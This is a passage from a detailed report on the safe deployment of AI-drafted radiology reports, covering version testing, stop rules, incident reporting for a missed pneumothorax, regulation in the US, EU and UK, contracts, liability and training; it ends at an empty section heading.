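Two other Royal College case studies show how much an ordinary update can change an AI's results. In one, a site upgraded the software on its mammography machines. The breast-screening AI had not changed, but the share of women it flagged for recall tripled, to nearly half. The AI was sensitive to the new contrast and image processing, and its recall rate returned to an acceptable level after the team set a new threshold. In the other, a department updated software that measures lung nodules on CT. When staff ran both versions on the same scans, they found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up.

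A report generator may not have a threshold that the hospital can reset, so the hospital may need to stop using it to draft reports for the affected scanner until the maker supplies a fix.

The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says that makers should notify customers before deploying a new version and supply release notes. The contract should make this binding and let the hospital refuse or delay an update. It should also cover changes that are easy to overlook, such as those to the prompt, the report template and any language model that another company hosts. Dolin and colleagues object to models that keep learning in use because, without a fixed version, nobody can say exactly what the hospital tested.

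Before switching to a new version, the hospital runs the old and new versions on the same fixed set of past films, including the enriched sets of rare emergencies from local testing. It compares the drafts film by film, because totals can hide new errors. Suppose the old version makes a critical error on 25 of 500 films and the new one on 22. The new version may have corrected 10 of the old errors and introduced 7 new ones. If 4 of those 7 are missed pneumothoraces, the hospital has good reason to refuse the update despite the lower total. It should also run the old version twice to see how much its drafts differ by chance.

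The maker shouldn't have access to the test films, because a model trained on them would do well on the test without being any safer. The hospital can add cases in which its audits found errors, but should keep a core of cases unchanged so that results stay comparable over the years.

A fixed test set can't show how the model performs after a scanner or its software changes, because all its films predate the change. The hospital needs new films. It can hide drafts for that scanner from radiologists for a week or two while auditors check a sample of them against the images, and then show drafts again. The same applies when the hospital takes over a clinic or starts receiving a different mix of patients.

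If a new version passes testing on past films, it can run hidden on live cases while radiologists continue to see drafts from the old one. The old version, with its prompt and settings, should stay installed after the switch, and staff should practise switching back to it. When they switch back, the software has to withdraw any unsigned drafts from the faulty version. Auditors can then use the log to list the reports from that version that radiologists have already signed. If the cause is a new scanner, switching back won't help, and the hospital has to suspend drafting for that scanner.

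### When to suspend drafting

The ICE Community's repost of the American College of Radiology's announcement lists "define stop rules" among the steps in the practice parameter, but the parameter sets no thresholds. The Royal College also leaves thresholds to each department. A hospital therefore has to choose its own, and simple rules can have unexpected effects.

The department that re-reads 50 reports a week has a residual error rate of 1.2% and wants to know quickly if that rate triples to 3.6%.

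| Suspend if a weekly sample contains | False suspensions a year | Average wait to detect a tripling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more critical errors | About 6 | About 2 weeks |
| 3 or more critical errors | About 1 | About 4 weeks |

The first rule would stop drafting every two months for no reason, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. The second would let about 36 faulty reports a week go out for a month. A better plan is to audit another 200 reports as soon as two errors appear, and to suspend drafting if that larger sample confirms the rise.

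Some events justify stopping without waiting for statistics. The thresholds below are a starting point that a hospital would adjust to its own volume and risk:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A draft attached to the wrong patient | Suspend all drafting |
| A model version that the hospital hasn't approved | Suspend all drafting, or return to the approved version |
| Two accepted drafts in a month that miss the same dangerous finding | Stop drafting for that type of film and re-test on the enriched set |
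| A weekly signal outside its control limits | Re-read 50 affected films within two working days |
| A new scanner or imaging protocol | Hide drafts for that scanner until auditors have checked a sample |
| An audited error rate clearly above that of reports written without drafts | Suspend all drafting |

The person on duty needs the authority to suspend drafting without waiting for a committee or for the maker to agree on the cause. Restarting should take longer, because the hospital first needs to identify the cause, repeat the tests that the faulty system would have failed, and run the system on live cases without showing radiologists its drafts.

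## Reporting errors and correcting reports

A doctor treating the patient may find a reporting error the next day, weeks before an audit does. Suppose a doctor drains fluid from around a patient's left lung with a needle, and the patient then has a chest X-ray on Monday afternoon. The automatically generated draft reads "No pneumothorax", and a radiologist signs it unchanged. On Tuesday morning the patient is short of breath. The ward doctor opens Monday's X-ray and sees the edge of a partly collapsed lung.

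### From the ward to the maker

The ward doctor treats the patient before reporting anything. This usually includes a new film, because the pneumothorax may have grown overnight. If the patient is getting worse quickly, the team may have to let the air out of the chest without waiting for the film.

The doctor then phones the radiology department, where a radiologist looks at Monday's film again and writes an addendum: "Small left pneumothorax, visible on this film but missing from the original report. Ward doctor informed by phone, Tuesday 09:40." The original text stays visible because other clinicians may already have acted on it. The addendum has to reach everyone who received the first report, including the general practitioner. If the drafting system uses earlier reports, it must also receive the addendum, or it could describe the pneumothorax as new in Tuesday's draft.

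The department also preserves the evidence, because running the model again on the same images may produce a different draft. The model version that wrote the original may soon be unavailable. The FDA's discussion paper for its advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), notes that generative devices may rely on models that change often. Staff stop the software from deleting the log entry, copy the draft and the images the model received, and ask the manufacturer to keep the version that wrote the draft. The manufacturer may have to ask another company that hosts part of the system to do the same.

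Either doctor can file the incident in the hospital's reporting system. The form should record whether the report began as an AI draft, and software should fill in this field from the log, since the ward doctor probably doesn't know. The department then discusses the case at a learning meeting, as the Royal College of Radiologists advises for AI errors. The meeting has to examine both the model's omission of the pneumothorax and the radiologist's failure to catch it.

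The maker needs the draft, the signed report, the model version and a copy of the film without the patient's name. The college suggests asking suppliers whether they collect incidents from all their sites and share them with customers. One hospital may see too few missed pneumothoraces to recognise a pattern. The company that sells the reporting platform may not have built the model, so the hospital should settle in advance which company investigates. A hospital that built its own model, as Northwestern did, should give the investigation to people who didn't develop it.

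A manufacturer's reply that the system worked as specified is no reason to withdraw an error report, because a single case can't show whether a miss is part of the expected error rate or the first sign of a fault. Even the model in Hong's study, which detected 95.3% of pneumothoraces, missed about one in 21.

### Telling the patient

Once the patient is stable, a senior doctor explains what happened and apologises. The patient needs to know that Monday's film showed the pneumothorax, that the report missed it, whether the delay changed the treatment and what the hospital will do next. In England, the legal duty of candour requires hospitals to have this conversation and follow it up in writing when an incident causes moderate harm or worse. A hospital should also tell a patient whose small pneumothorax healed on its own, because the correction is now in their record.

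The explanation should mention both the software and the failed check, since both contributed to the error. Patients told the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare that they want to know when AI is used in their care, according to the government announcement *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. A doctor could tell the patient, "Software wrote the first version of this report. A radiologist checked and signed it, and we missed the air around your lung."

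Patients can also find errors themselves. Someone with pain on the right side may notice that the report describes the left. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body wants patients and staff to have easy ways to raise concerns about AI, as Taylor (2026) reports in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*. A phone number beside the report in the patient's online record would be an inexpensive first step.

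### Why errors go unreported

If the radiologist had noticed the omission on Monday and typed "small left pneumothorax" before signing, the report would have been correct and nobody would have had a reason to complain. The department would probably have no incident form for the error, even though only the radiologist's check would have kept it from reaching the ward.

When a radiologist misses an omission in an AI-written draft, the final report carries the radiologist's name, so an investigator may classify the event as ordinary human error. The ward doctor can't correct that classification without knowing that AI wrote the draft.

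The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare received at least 749 responses to its call for evidence, in which healthcare professionals named workload as a significant reason for under-reporting of safety incidents in general. Responses also suggested that some professionals didn't know that the Yellow Card scheme, the UK's system for reporting problems with medicines and devices, already covers AI devices. People chose whether to respond, so the responses can't be used to estimate how many professionals don't know this.

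Fear of blame may discourage some staff from reporting errors. In the United States, filing a device report is not an admission that the device or the staff caused the harm. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* quotes this rule, which hospitals could print on the reporting form.

At Northwestern's rate, filing an incident form for every addendum would still capture only a small share of the critical errors in signed reports.

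### Finding near misses in the edits

Comparing the stored draft with the signed report can show what the radiologist corrected, without anyone filling in a form. If 6% of 1,000 weekly drafts have a critical error and reviewers correct four-fifths of them, the log gains 48 near misses a week, while 12 errors reach signed reports.

Those 48 are hard to find among all the edits radiologists make for style. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance, since deleting "no" reverses a finding while rewriting a whole sentence may not change the meaning.

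Software can instead turn each text into a list of statements that record whether each finding is present, its side, size and certainty, the position of tubes, and any advice. Comparing the two lists filters out most differences in style. Fixed rules can then pick out changes to any finding on a short list of dangerous ones, and a language model can sort the other changes.

| Radiologist's edit | Likely meaning | Next step |
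|---|---|---|
| Adds "small left pneumothorax" | Critical omission in the draft | A second radiologist checks the film |
| Changes "right effusion" to "left effusion" | Wrong side in the draft | A second radiologist checks the film |
| Deletes "unchanged" from a patient's first X-ray report | Invented comparison | Software adds it to the monthly count |
| Changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" | Different judgement or new clinical information | A radiologist checks a sample |
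| Changes "no pleural effusion" to "no effusion" | Style | A radiologist checks a small sample for sorting errors |

The second radiologist is needed because an edit doesn't prove that the draft was wrong. Some readers in Khoobi's study evidently changed correct AI suggestions to wrong ones. An edit can also follow a phone call from the ward that gave the radiologist information the model lacked. For possible critical errors, the software can display one question when the radiologist signs the report, such as "Did the draft miss this pneumothorax?"

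Near misses can fall because reviewers have become less careful. If reviewers go from missing 20% of 60 faulty drafts a week to missing 40%, near misses fall from 48 to 36, while errors in signed reports double from 12 to 24. A department that tracked only edits would think the model had improved, so it needs to consider the near-miss count alongside its audit of signed reports.

The Royal College asks departments to report adverse incidents to the regulator, and its definition includes events that almost caused an injury. Taken literally, this could mean some 2,500 reports a year from one department, more than people would have time to write or read. A workable compromise is to report near misses individually if they could have caused serious harm or if they form a pattern, and to send the maker a monthly summary of the rest, with the model version and the total number of drafts. The maker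 can use that total to calculate an error rate, which it can't do from individual incident reports alone.

### Reporting channels in late 2026

The duties below apply when the drafting product is a regulated medical device.

| | The hospital | The maker |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Must report device-related deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker | Must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA |
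| European Union | Reports to the maker or the national authority, with duties that vary by country | Must report serious incidents to the national authority |
| United Kingdom | Files the incident locally and sends a Yellow Card to the regulator | Must monitor the device and report serious incidents to the regulator |

In the United States, if Tuesday's patient needs a chest drain, the hospital must decide whether the delay caused a serious injury. The legal definition includes harm that needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. If the draft may have contributed to such an injury, the hospital must tell the software's maker. The deadline for reporting a death is 10 working days, according to *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026), and it would be sensible to meet the same deadline for an injury.

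The maker normally has 30 days to report to the FDA, or five if the problem requires remedial action. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody but could cause death or serious injury. A hospital doesn't have to report a draft that the radiologist corrected, but once it tells the maker, including through the monthly summary, the maker has to consider whether the error was a reportable malfunction. Clinicians and patients can also report voluntarily to the FDA through its MedWatch programme. Another network, MedSun, collects device reports from more than 300 clinical facilities (FDA, 2026).

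In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single public database for reports on all the products it regulates, and planned for it to replace the device database, MAUDE, by the end of May. In June, Chen described the move as complete, but The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used MAUDE in mid-July. Anyone looking for past reports should search both. The duty to report is the same under either system.

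Under the EU Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must report serious incidents to national authorities, with shorter deadlines for the most serious cases. Under device law, incidents include malfunctions and deterioration in a device's performance (European Commission, 2025, draft guidance). An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in someone's health. If the software misses a pneumothorax, the error can therefore count as a serious incident even if ward staff catch it before the patient is harmed.

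The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm such as death or serious harm to health (DLA Piper, 2025), which excludes near misses. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its maker, to report serious incidents. For AI that is itself a medical device, the article as adopted in 2024 limits this duty to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers harm to health. A missed pneumothorax would therefore be reported through device vigilance, while unlawful discrimination against a group of patients might also require a report under the AI Act.

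Makers of drafting systems don't yet have to file that second kind of report. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed parts of the Act. According to the law firm CMS, high-risk rules for AI in medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028. The delay doesn't affect device vigilance.

In the United Kingdom, the hospital files the incident in its own system, such as Datix. In England, the details also go to a national NHS service for learning from patient safety events. The hospital sends a separate Yellow Card report to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The Royal College tells departments to send this report independently of the vendor, so the hospital shouldn't wait for the vendor to accept that the software was at fault.

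Some text tools fall outside these device channels. The MHRA doesn't regulate certain voice tools that only transcribe or summarise conversations or draft letters for a clinician to review, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. That guidance doesn't cover report-restructuring tools, but they might be treated similarly. The hospital should still record the error locally and tell the supplier, because omitting "no" from a report is just as dangerous when the tool isn't a device.

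The reporting rules may soon change. The commission recommended improving the Yellow Card scheme, creating a way for manufacturers to report worsening performance before it harms anyone, and letting the public look up adverse incidents for a particular AI device. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October 2026, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), but hospitals have to use the existing channels until the changes take effect.

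### What device databases capture

MAUDE held more than 16 million device reports before its planned retirement, according to Chen, but the FDA warns against using the data to calculate how often a problem happens, track its rate over time or compare devices. Many events go unreported, the FDA can't confirm the cause of many others, and the database lacks figures on how often people use each device. If one drafting product has 40 reports and another has 4, the first may be more dangerous, or it may have ten times as many users, or its customers may report problems more conscientiously.

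AI errors are also hard to find in MAUDE. Its public fields include the brand, model number, product code and type of problem, but there is no specific field for whether AI wrote a text or which software version was used. A search can find reports about a named product, but it may not separate drafting errors from other faults in a large reporting platform, and it won't find a missed pneumothorax that the hospital recorded as a radiologist's mistake. Hospitals can make their own reports easier to find by writing "AI draft report" and the software version in the description.

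Chen writes that AEMS publishes new device reports within about a day, whereas MAUDE updated monthly. Faster publication could reveal a sudden cluster of errors sooner, but only if hospitals recognise and report them. For a hospital choosing a product, finding no reports is therefore weak evidence that the product is safe.

### A six-week look-back

Suppose the maker investigates Tuesday's case and finds that an update six weeks earlier made the system crop the top of some films, where air often collects. The hospital has suspended drafting, but its radiologists signed 1,000 drafted reports a week since the update, so 6,000 reports are in question. The radiologists saw the full films and will have corrected many of the omissions, but nobody knows which ones they missed.

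Re-reading every film at Northwestern's rate of 189 seconds each would take one radiologist about 315 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. The hospital can use the log to shorten the list if the fault affected only one scanner or one type of film. It then has to rank the remaining reports by how likely each is to be wrong and how much harm finding the error now could still prevent.

Those two considerations can conflict. A pneumothorax from last week may still be growing, while one from six weeks ago has probably healed or already sent the patient back to hospital. Reviewers should therefore start with the newest films. If the fault had hidden possible lung cancers, old films would be just as urgent, because those patients may still be waiting for a diagnosis. Deaths also need a prompt review, since the hospital may have to report them and owes the family an explanation.

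Software can help with the ranking. At three seconds a film, the previous version of the model could process all 6,000 in five hours, and a separate pneumothorax detector could check them as well. Staff then look for films on which either tool reports a pneumothorax and the signed report doesn't. The figures below are invented, with 30 missed pneumothoraces in all:

| Order | Group | Reports | Missed pneumothoraces |
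|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software reports a pneumothorax and the signed report doesn't | 120 | 18 |
| 2 | Others after a chest injury or procedure, or on a ventilator | 480 | 6 |
| 3 | Others, accepted unchanged | 3,000 | 5 |
| 4 | Others, edited | 2,400 | 1 |

Within each group, radiologists start with the newest films. The first 600 reports take about 32 hours and contain 24 of the 30 misses. Because this finding is so dangerous, the hospital should plan to re-read the other 5,400 as well, more slowly, unless the maker can prove that the fault didn't affect those films. Checking only a random sample would leave too much uncertainty. If radiologists re-read 600 of the 5,400 and found no misses, the rest could still include about 25 at the usual 95% confidence level.

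The radiologists re-reading the films record their own findings before they open the signed report, as in an audit. When they find a missed finding, they call whoever is now looking after the patient, since the patient may have gone home weeks ago. Each confirmed error gets an addendum even if the patient has recovered, because a future radiologist may compare a new film with the old report.

The hospital should tell the manufacturer and the regulator about the fault at once, before it has finished re-reading the affected films, and send the number of films re-read and errors found later. In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists' AI registry can help it find and warn other hospitals that use the same product. The incident stays open until the hospital has contacted the affected patients, corrected their reports and tested the manufacturer's repair on the films that the faulty version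 got wrong.

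## Who is responsible inside the hospital

In the missed pneumothorax case, the radiologist signed the report, the hospital chose the system, and the maker released the faulty update. Any of them could have prevented the error, and afterwards each can blame the others. A hospital can limit this by naming one owner for each control before it starts using automatically generated drafts.

### An owner for every control

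| Control | Owner | Who checks that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the system and its scope | AI governance committee | Hospital board |
| Local testing and training of users | Named clinical lead | AI governance committee |
| Scope settings, automated checks, logs and the off switch | IT team | Safety or quality office |
| Reading the images and signing | Signing clinician | Auditors, from a sample of reports |
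| Audits and incident follow-up | Safety or quality office | AI governance committee |
| Notice of changes and investigation of faults | Maker | Clinical lead, using the contract |

The clinical lead has usually asked for the system and wants it to succeed, so someone else has to approve it. Under the American College of Radiology's practice parameter, a clinical champion brings the request to the governance group but isn't a member. The group needs at least one physician who can interpret the images without AI, and its members should be impartial about the product under review. At a hospital that built its own model, this rule would keep the developers out of the decision.

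The safety office can use a short monthly checklist to confirm that auditors re-read the planned number of reports, the running version matches the approved one, no one has changed the scope settings, and the last test of the off switch worked. The office reports any failures to the committee and the board.

Any signing clinician may discard a draft. The radiologist on duty may suspend drafting for the whole department, and the on-call IT team carries out the suspension. Only the committee may restart drafting, and only after the safety office confirms that the required tests are complete.

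### What professional and accreditation bodies ask for

The American College of Radiology launched ARCH-AI in June 2024 as the first national AI quality programme for US radiology facilities. To earn recognition, a department attests that it has a governance group, an inventory of its AI tools, local testing and monitoring. It also promises to join the Assess-AI registry if feasible, according to a February 2026 letter from the college. That registry doesn't cover report drafting, so a department can earn recognition without anyone outside the department seeing how often its drafts are wrong. The college is working towards formal accreditation, with approval expected in spring 2027, according to AuntMinnie.

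The college's practice parameter, issued in May 2026, deals with drafting more directly. It covers generative AI tools, whether or not they work from images, and recommends extra oversight for any model that the FDA doesn't regulate, including one the hospital built. This oversight can include review by the hospital's research ethics board, more resources for monitoring and a further legal check. The parameter also advises against permanently storing AI output or passing it on unless a qualified clinician has incorporated it into the report. A hospital can follow this advice and still have drafts to audit by keeping them for a fixed period in a restricted log outside the patient's record.

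*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) is a joint statement by five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. It mentions report generation only in passing, but its method of assessing risk works well for drafts. For each type of error, the hospital assesses how often it happens, how likely staff are to notice it, whether they would correct it and what harm would follow if they didn't. Omissions are a high risk on this test because they are hard to notice. The statement also calls for a plan for handling failures and a re-evaluation at least once a year. Yearly re-evaluation is too infrequent for a drafting system that may change several times a year.

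Later documents cover more specific topics. *Artificial intelligence implementation in pediatric radiology* (2026), a multi-society statement, points out that most current AI products and guidelines focus on adults. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has published separate positions on generative and autonomous AI and wants its members to supervise both closely, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*.

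The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes clinicians and companies. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* has seven elements:

- policies and governance
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- quality monitoring
- voluntary, confidential reporting of safety events
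- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

The guidance says that hospitals should name someone with technical expertise to lead AI use, and keep the board informed of results and adverse events. None of its elements covers drafted image reports. It also says that hospitals can check tools for administrative or documentation tasks less often than tools that inform clinical decisions, so a hospital that classed report drafting as documentation would monitor it too little.

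The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) creates a similar difficulty. It rates AI as medium impact if people review all its output and keep full control, and as high impact if it substantially influences important clinical decisions. Image-to-report generation fits both descriptions. The experiments on automation bias support the higher rating, because a reviewer with formal control may still follow a wrong draft.

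In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certificate for hospitals, and the coalition published eight playbooks for applying the guidance. The certificate covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and training, but doesn't validate individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. It can show that a hospital has a process for monitoring drafts, but it doesn't measure how many pneumothoraces the drafts miss.

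The clearest rule on drafted text is in a 2026 consultation draft from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists. *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* requires radiologists to verify the accuracy and context of any report written by a large language model, but doesn't specify how much time they should have to do it.

### What the purchase contract must settle

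The middle column of the table gives terms from the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide, which US healthcare providers and device companies wrote together. The last column adds terms a hospital needs for report drafting.

| Subject | Term in the guide | Addition for report drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 30 days' notice, or 72 hours for security patches, with a right to delay or refuse | Security patches must not include changes to the model or prompt |
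| Logs | Right to audit security controls | The hospital can export every draft, warning and version number itself |
| Performance | Agreed thresholds, and notice when performance falls | Critical errors and omissions per report, with the number of drafts |
| Patient data | No training on hospital data without explicit written consent | The same consent for radiologists' edits |
| Liability | Written allocation for errors made by the AI | The clinician's review doesn't release the maker from liability |
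| End of product | 12 to 18 months' notice | The maker keeps old versions while an investigation is open |

Reading 500 test films takes about 26 hours at Northwestern's pace without drafts, not counting the time to compare the old and new versions. A department can fit that into the 30-day notice period but hardly into the 72-hour one. If an urgent patch also changes the model, the safer course is to install it and suspend drafting until the test is finished.

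US hospitals normally sign a business associate agreement with any company that handles patient data. IAPP's *Privacy before procurement* warns that this agreement may let the company use the data for its own management, while separate product terms let it use customer data to improve the service. For a drafting product, the most valuable data are probably the radiologists' edits, because they show the maker where its model went wrong. Sharing them could make the product safer for everyone, but the hospital should agree to it knowingly. The Joint Commission and its partner also suggest banning attempts to re-identify patients and setting rules on who may use or sell the model's output and local performance data.

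The guide suggests a contract term that makes test results and performance figures confidential, which could stop a hospital from warning another about missed pneumothoraces. The guide protects reports to regulators, but the contract should also let the hospital share safety results with other hospitals, affected patients and the courts.

### Who should pay when a signed report is wrong

The person who signs the report may not have chosen the system, can't inspect the model and may never have seen its test results. Yet under the Royal College's draft, radiologists will hold medicolegal responsibility for interpreting images whether or not they use AI. The American College of Radiology's practice parameter makes both the practice and the physician liable for care. Brady and colleagues say that liability may also extend to the developer and to the organisation that introduced the system. *New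 Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) says it remains unclear in the United States who must set the rules, validate the models and pay when things go wrong.

The main argument for leaving liability with the signer is that they are the last to see both the image and the text before a treating doctor relies on the report. A signer who expects to answer for mistakes has a reason to check carefully. The patient also knows whom to hold responsible and doesn't have to prove which part of the software failed. In an October 2025 letter to the White House science office, the American College of Radiology argued that licensed users should take responsibility for medical practice that combines people and AI, and that any future autonomous systems should operate only under their oversight. This position also serves radiologists' interests because it keeps them in charge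 of the work, and the same letter asks for payment for clinicians who use AI.

The argument for sharing liability is that the maker and the hospital also affect how many errors reach signed reports. With 6% of drafts containing a critical error and reviewers missing 20% of those, 12 in every 1,000 signed reports contain a critical error, assuming reviewers add none. Halving either percentage reduces that to 6. Only the maker can do much to reduce the share of faulty drafts. The share that reviewers miss depends partly on the hospital, which sets their workload and decides how drafts appear on screen. If the signer pays for every error, the maker and the hospital have less financial reason to prevent errors.

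Sharing liability also has drawbacks. Makers may raise prices or narrow the intended use, and a patient could wait years for compensation while three insurers argue over who owes it. A reviewer who expects the maker to pay might also check reports less carefully, although professional discipline would still apply.

On balance, the case for sharing responsibility is stronger, provided the signer remains answerable for failing to examine the images. The hospital would answer for unsafe working conditions or skipped controls, and the maker for defects and undisclosed changes. The hospital could compensate the patient first and then recover the maker's share under the contract. Makers have reason to resist this, and the Coordinating Council lists one-sided contract terms among the ways vendors shift risk to healthcare organisations.

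Professional guidance may also matter in court. The American College of Radiology says its practice parameter isn't a legal standard of care, but the preamble cites an Arizona appeals judge who found such documents useful in deciding what a doctor owed a patient. Baker Donelson's *AI governance in health care* suggests that the Joint Commission's certificate could serve as evidence of responsible practice. The certificate could also help a patient's lawyer if the hospital had promised audits that it didn't carry out.

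### How mock jurors judge radiologists who used AI

Two American experiments tested how ordinary people assign blame when a radiologist misses something. A team led by Grayson Baird of Brown University published the first in NEJM AI in May 2025. Its 1,334 adult participants acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

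The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions, one of which didn't mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either were or weren't told its error rate. Jurors were more likely to blame a radiologist who missed something the AI had found, but less so if they knew the error rate, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Local test results could therefore help defend a radiologist, which is another reason not to cover them with a confidentiality clause.

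The second experiment, from 2026, used the brain bleed again. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case. The AI flagged the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist called it normal. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury. The 282 jurors each heard one of two versions, which differed only in how the radiologist had worked.

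| How the radiologist worked | Jurors siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Saw the AI's result, then read the scan once | 74.7% |
| Read the scan, saw the AI's result, then read it again | 52.9% |
| No AI, for comparison | 56.3% |

These figures come from AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*. If the two groups were about the same size, the true difference between the first two rows is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. The comparison with no AI is weaker. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes only two randomised groups, both with AI, so the 56.3% figure for no AI probably comes from the earlier experiment, which used the same case.

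The radiologist overruled the AI in both versions of the experiment, although AuntMinnie describes the jurors as penalising doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp an AI finding. The experiment therefore doesn't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who signed a draft that left out the bleed. The earlier experiment comes closer to that situation. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors in that experiment were more lenient when the radiologist had agreed with the AI than when the two disagreed.

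That leniency could encourage the wrong behaviour. A radiologist who deletes a true finding from a draft leaves a record of having overruled the AI, while one who accepts an omission can say that the software missed it too. Some radiologists may therefore leave doubtful findings in the report, which would lead to more unnecessary scans. Real juries also hear expert witnesses and lawyers on both sides, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. But the second experiment does give radiologists a legal reason, as well as a safety reason, to read the image before they see the draft.

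### Training and time to review

The American College of Radiology recommends documented training before use, a log of who has completed it, and further sessions when users find new problems. The planted-error test for drafts is also a good training exercise if radiologists then see which errors they missed. The clinical lead can withhold a radiologist's login until they have done the exercise. New staff and temporary radiologists need the same training, but Brady and colleagues note that hospitals often forget about staff turnover.

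Training can't make up for a target that leaves radiologists no time to look at the image. The average time saving at Northwestern is equivalent to reading about 22.5 films an hour instead of 19. If a manager makes 22.5 the new target but the real saving is only 19 seconds per film, the lower estimate from the same study, radiologists have to save another 10 seconds on every film, and the easiest way is to spend less time looking at the image.

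The American College of Radiology told the US health department in February 2026 that checking AI output often adds to radiologists' work in the short term, and that Medicare has no consistent way of paying for it. The college has a financial interest in saying so, and drafts saved time at Northwestern. But its point about unpaid work also applies to audits, committee meetings and training, none of which appear in a count of films per hour. Before a hospital raises any target, it should include these hours in the rota and have an audit show that signed reports are no worse.

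### Loss of skill among trainees

Brady and colleagues warn that radiologists may lose the skill to do a task that software has taken over, and that this matters most when the software fails and they have to do the task themselves. Trainees face a greater risk, because they may never acquire the skill. The novices in the Aachen eye-tracking study, for example, spent much less time looking at the image when AI had filled in the template than when they wrote free text.

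The Royal College's consultation draft proposes that trainees interpret the image before they see any AI analysis. It favours marks that the viewer can switch on and off, because some systems save the AI's marks as part of a new image, and trainees can't disregard marks they have already seen. The software can likewise hide the AI's draft report until the trainee has written findings and an impression, then show both versions side by side for teaching. This loses most of the time saving on trainees' films, which the department should accept as part of training.

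Qualified radiologists, too, need practice reporting without drafts, because they will have to do it whenever someone suspends the system. They get this practice from the randomly chosen films that the department reports without drafts for its audit comparison.

### What a small hospital can manage

Small providers often have limited IT, stretched compliance staff and little power to negotiate with vendors, according to CHCANYS, which represents community health centres in New York State. The Coordinating Council suggests that rural and smaller organisations start with a short list of essential questions for vendors. A short list reduces the paperwork, but a small hospital still needs to audit about as many reports as a large one to measure the same error rate.

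Re-reading 50 reports a week takes about 2.6 hours. If each automatically drafted report saves 19 seconds, a hospital needs about 500 of them a week to make up that time. A hospital with only 100 a week saves about half an hour and so loses more than two hours overall, not counting software costs or time spent in committee meetings.

Several small hospitals can share a committee, a test set and a pool of auditors if they use the same version of the product, and they can negotiate the contract together. Each hospital still needs its own check that images and drafts reach the right patient's record, and a person on site or on call who can switch drafting off. A hospital that can't arrange this could use the product only to restructure text that a radiologist has already dictated, or delay deployment.

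## What regulators and the law require

Software that writes findings from an image is usually a medical device, and its maker needs authorisation before selling it. Software that only restructures dictated text may reach hospitals without a device regulator's review. A drafting tool's legal status therefore affects how much evidence someone outside the hospital has already checked.

### When drafting software is a medical device

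US law defines a medical device by its intended use, such as diagnosing disease. Since 2016 the law has excluded software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument. It must display or analyse medical information, support a health professional, and let that professional independently check the basis for any recommendation.

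Software that generates reports from images fails the first condition, so it remains a device even if a radiologist reviews every draft. The American College of Radiology similarly told the FDA in a January 2025 letter that software that drafts reports from images is likely a radiology device.

Impression generation can meet all four conditions, because the radiologist has just dictated the findings and can check the impression against them. In its January 2026 guidance on decision-support software, the FDA is lenient towards software that proposes a summary of a radiologist's own findings, provided the radiologist can review and revise it. Software that only restructures a report is usually further from the definition of a medical device, since it offers no new opinion about the patient.

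| Task | Likely US status | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Writing findings from an image | Device | The maker needs FDA authorisation and a quality system, and must report serious incidents |
| Writing an impression from dictated findings | Often outside active FDA regulation | The hospital has to test the software without an FDA review to start from |
| Sorting dictated text into a template | Usually not a device | The same, with the contract as the main hold over the maker |

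Some products, such as HOPPR's Presto (on sale since June 2026, according to Imaging Technology News), don't fit into one row. When a tool writes up other companies' AI findings, its template can add claims that no model made, though its maker could argue that only the image models are devices. If a pneumothorax detector finds nothing and the template prints "lungs clear", the report also excludes pneumonia, which no software looked for. A hospital should ask which functions the FDA has authorised, and for which findings.

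### US products in December 2026

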